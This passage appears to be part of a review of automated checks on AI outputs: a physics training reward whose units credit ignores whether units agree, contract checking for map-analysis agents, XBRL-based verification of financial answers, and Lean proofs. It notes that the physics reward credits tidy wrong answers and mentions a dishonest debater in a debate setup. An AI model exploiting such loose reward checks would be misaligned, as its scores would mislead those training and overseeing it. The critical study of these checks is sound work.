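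Some checks of units test much less than their names suggest. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems and compared two rewards. The simple reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The detailed reward also gave partial credit, including 0.15 for what the paper calls dimensional consistency.

The implementation awards the 0.15 if the solution contains at least one unit and the program recognises every unit it finds. It doesn't test whether the units agree. A solution that calculated "3.50 feet − 3.20 m = 0.30 m" would receive the credit, because the program recognises both feet and metres.

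A solution could earn another 0.10 for putting its answer in the required box and 0.20 for a fraction that the program could read, and it lost 0.25 for breaking a conservation law. The total couldn't exceed 1. A correct answer normally earned the full 1 even without the extras, so partial credit mainly affected the scores of wrong answers. In a worked example where the right answer is 19.6 newtons, an attempt that answers 42.0 with tidy units and fractions earns 0.45, while one that gives no final answer earns 0. Training compares attempts at the same problem, so it discourages the tidy wrong answer less than the missing one.

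With the same random seed and amount of training, the simple reward did better on three of four sets of open-ended problems, by 4.9 to 8.9 percentage points, and nearly tied on the fourth. But this compares only one run of each, and on the set with the largest difference, repeating the simple version with other seeds produced scores with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Yang tested all the kinds of partial credit together, so the results don't show that the credit for units caused the lower scores. Yang did not test a reward for units that actually agree.

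### Contracts for map analysis

GISAgentBench found that agents analysing maps often finish without an error message but give the wrong result. *GeoContra* (Xiao, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by attaching a contract to each task, a file that lists the conditions a valid analysis must meet. The contract specifies the coordinate reference system (CRS) of each map layer, the columns the output needs, the operations the program must use and the shortcuts it must avoid. For a task about walking times to hospitals, the contract requires minutes as the unit and routes along the street network, and forbids straight-line distances.

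A model writes a Python program for the task, and the system checks it in three ways. Before running the program, it looks for errors in the code, such as measuring a distance while positions are still in degrees. It then runs the program and looks for impossible results, such as negative travel times or missing rows. Finally, it confirms that the program used the kind of operation the task requires. If the program fails any check, the model gets a description of the problem and tries again. The number of attempts is limited.

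The researchers tested this on 7,079 tasks with real map data from 15 areas of Greater Boston. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Model | Program ran | Ran and met the contract | Ran but broke the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 alone | 90.9% | 47.6% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 with GeoContra | 98.2% | 77.5% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 94.7% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with GeoContra | 97.6% | 81.5% | 16.1% |

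Running without a crash was therefore a poor sign of a valid analysis. The system roughly halved the share of programs that ran but broke the contract. In a smaller test, it raised the average success rate of 11 open models from 18.3% to 44.9%, with every one improving.

These gains probably overstate the effect of the checking itself. The models working alone received the request and a description of the data, including each layer's CRS, but not the contract's constraints. GeoContra also gave them the constraints, the expected methods and the forbidden ones before they wrote any code. Xiao and colleagues compared only these two setups, so some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V4 failed alone but met the contract on its first attempt once it had the constraints.

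GeoContra also uses the contract to judge success, counting a program as correct if it runs and breaks none of the listed rules. GISAgentBench instead compared each output with a correct file. Under GeoContra's test, a program that measures in a projected CRS unsuited to Boston could pass if the contract requires only a projected CRS. The rate of correct answers may therefore be below 77.5% or 81.5%.

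It is also unclear how many of the corrected programs mixed conventions. The four repairs the paper describes involve a negative travel time, a straight-line distance, a wrong data type and a missing spatial operation. Its listed code checks include a test for measuring in degrees, but no separate test that two layers share a CRS. Such a test would be easy to add because the contract already records each layer's CRS.

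In ordinary work, the larger problem is who writes the contract. Xiao and colleagues generated theirs from templates for nine kinds of task, but a new request has no contract until someone works out which conventions matter. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can't resolve a distinction the contract leaves out.

### Like for like in company accounts

Companies in the United States already file their accounts in a machine-readable format called XBRL, which labels each figure with a concept, a period and a unit. A checker can look up these labels in the official filing instead of relying on the model's copy. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) used XBRL to check numerical answers to questions about company accounts.

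A language model reads the question and proposes the figures, period, unit and formula needed to answer it. A program then finds each figure in the filing and accepts it only if its period and unit match the proposed ones. The formula must come from the question, the filing or a documented definition, never from the answer under test. Z3, a logic solver, then checks whether the answer is consistent with the figures and the formula. If the program can't find a figure or a supported formula, it gives no verdict.

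One question is about Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. The filing lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, a total of $62,151 million. If a model added the 2025 research and development figure to the 2024 figure for selling and administration, $26,097 million, it would get $60,647 million. Both figures are correct and in millions of dollars, but their sum isn't Apple's total for any year. VeriFin would reject it because only 2025 figures fit the plan.

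In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 600 questions and got 92 wrong. VeriFin accepted none of the wrong answers, while the four methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and all 92. Of the 508 correct answers, VeriFin accepted 455, rejected 46 and gave no verdict on seven. Kekatos and colleagues report the result for wrong answers as covering 600 incorrect claims, which makes that part of the test look more than six times as large as it was.

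Results were similar for five other answer models and two more sets of questions, where no accepted answer that the researchers could assess was wrong. But the main test suits the method unusually well, because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the same relationships between line items that VeriFin uses to check answers. On 67 questions from FinanceBench, an existing collection, VeriFin gave no verdict on 13 of Haiku's answers.

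A newer system, *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also checks for some mismatches of scope. Its "like for like" rule compares the period, unit, scale, company or business segment, and accounting basis of figures before a calculation combines them. The rule resembles the one for points with an origin but compares more labels. It can't require every label to match, since a growth rate needs figures from two years, so the settings for each dataset specify which labels must match.

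Guan and colleagues also examined 190 of AI agents' wrong answers to financial questions. They classified 8 (4.2%) as combining incompatible figures, 32 as using a wrong definition, formula or interpretation, and 145 as having missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. One agent compared Walmart's figure for 2025 with Tesla's for 2024. Another, asked how large a part of Caterpillar its Resource Industries segment is, divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. The right denominator, the revenue of all reportable segments, gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both denominators.

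The Caterpillar error is clearly a mismatch of scope, but it could equally be classed as a wrong definition. The eight cases are therefore not an upper limit, and neither is the small share of failures that GISAgentBench labelled as CRS errors. A single language model call assigned each answer to one category, and no person checked the labels.

The next table shows what FinVerify and an ordinary AI judge did with all 357 answers in that dataset. Some counts are derived from published percentages.

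| Answers | Verdict | AI judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 wrong | Accepted | 120 | 21 |
| | Rejected | 69 | 135 |
| | No verdict | 1 | 34 |
| 167 correct | Accepted | 155 | 69 |
| | Rejected | 12 | 65 |
| | No verdict | 0 | 33 |

FinVerify let through far fewer wrong answers than the judge but accepted well under half of the correct ones. A person would have to review every answer it didn't accept, which may be worthwhile for an investment decision but too slow for routine questions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since FinVerify could read filing tables that the judge didn't have, and its designers had derived their rules from the same 190 errors. They didn't report results for each rule, so we don't know how much the like-for-like check contributed.

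FinVerify also relies on a language model, which writes the labels that the rule compares. The model must supply a quotation for each figure, and a program confirms that the quotation is in the source and contains the number. The model can still assign the wrong period or unit, and Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often it does. In the flood example, the quotation "floor 3.50 m" would pass the program's check even if the model mislabeled the height as NAVD 88.

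### When the formula isn't the question

VeriFin rejected some correct answers because its checker mismatched definitions. In one case, the checker tested a correct answer for the 2025 financial year against figures from 2026. In another, it treated the net value of a company's property, from which depreciation had already been deducted, as the gross value, and then wrongly adjusted it for depreciation. The solver made no logical error in either case, but it answered a different question from the one the user had asked.

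Such mistakes usually lead to rejection, which helps explain the absence of false acceptances. A wrong answer passes only if the checker's own mistake produces the same wrong number. That is unlikely if the two mistakes are unrelated, but more likely if the same language model misreads the question both when answering and when checking.

Proof assistants such as Lean address part of this problem. In Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. Each name refers to one definition throughout. In the debate about counting primes, the dishonest debater included 5 in both the range from 0 to 5 and the range from 5 to 10. A Lean proof would have to define the ranges first, and the faulty addition would then fail. Likewise, if someone defines heights above NGVD 29 and heights above NAVD 88 as different types, Lean won't accept a subtraction that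 mixes them unless someone has defined that operation.

A reader can still misunderstand what a formal statement means. Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) have no negative values, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose a program records the floor height and the flood height as natural numbers of centimetres, both correctly in NAVD 88. The clearance is then 304 − 320 = 0. One can prove in Lean that the clearance is never below zero, for any house and any flood. The theorem is correct for Lean's subtraction, but a homeowner who reads it in the ordinary sense will think the floor can't be under water.

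People still have much less to check, because they can concentrate on the final statement and the definitions behind it instead of following every step of a long proof. Someone who knows how Lean subtracts natural numbers would notice the problem with the clearance in a few minutes.

For everyday claims, even writing the formal statement can be difficult. Kekatos and colleagues discuss the claim "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025". Before a solver can check it, someone has to decide what fell. Suppose 25,000 people out of a labour force of 500,000 were unemployed at the start of the year, and 22,500 out of 450,000 at the end. The number of unemployed people fell by 10%, but the unemployment rate stayed at 5%. A solver can confirm the claim if it refers to the number and refute it if it refers to the rate, but it can't determine which one the speaker meant.
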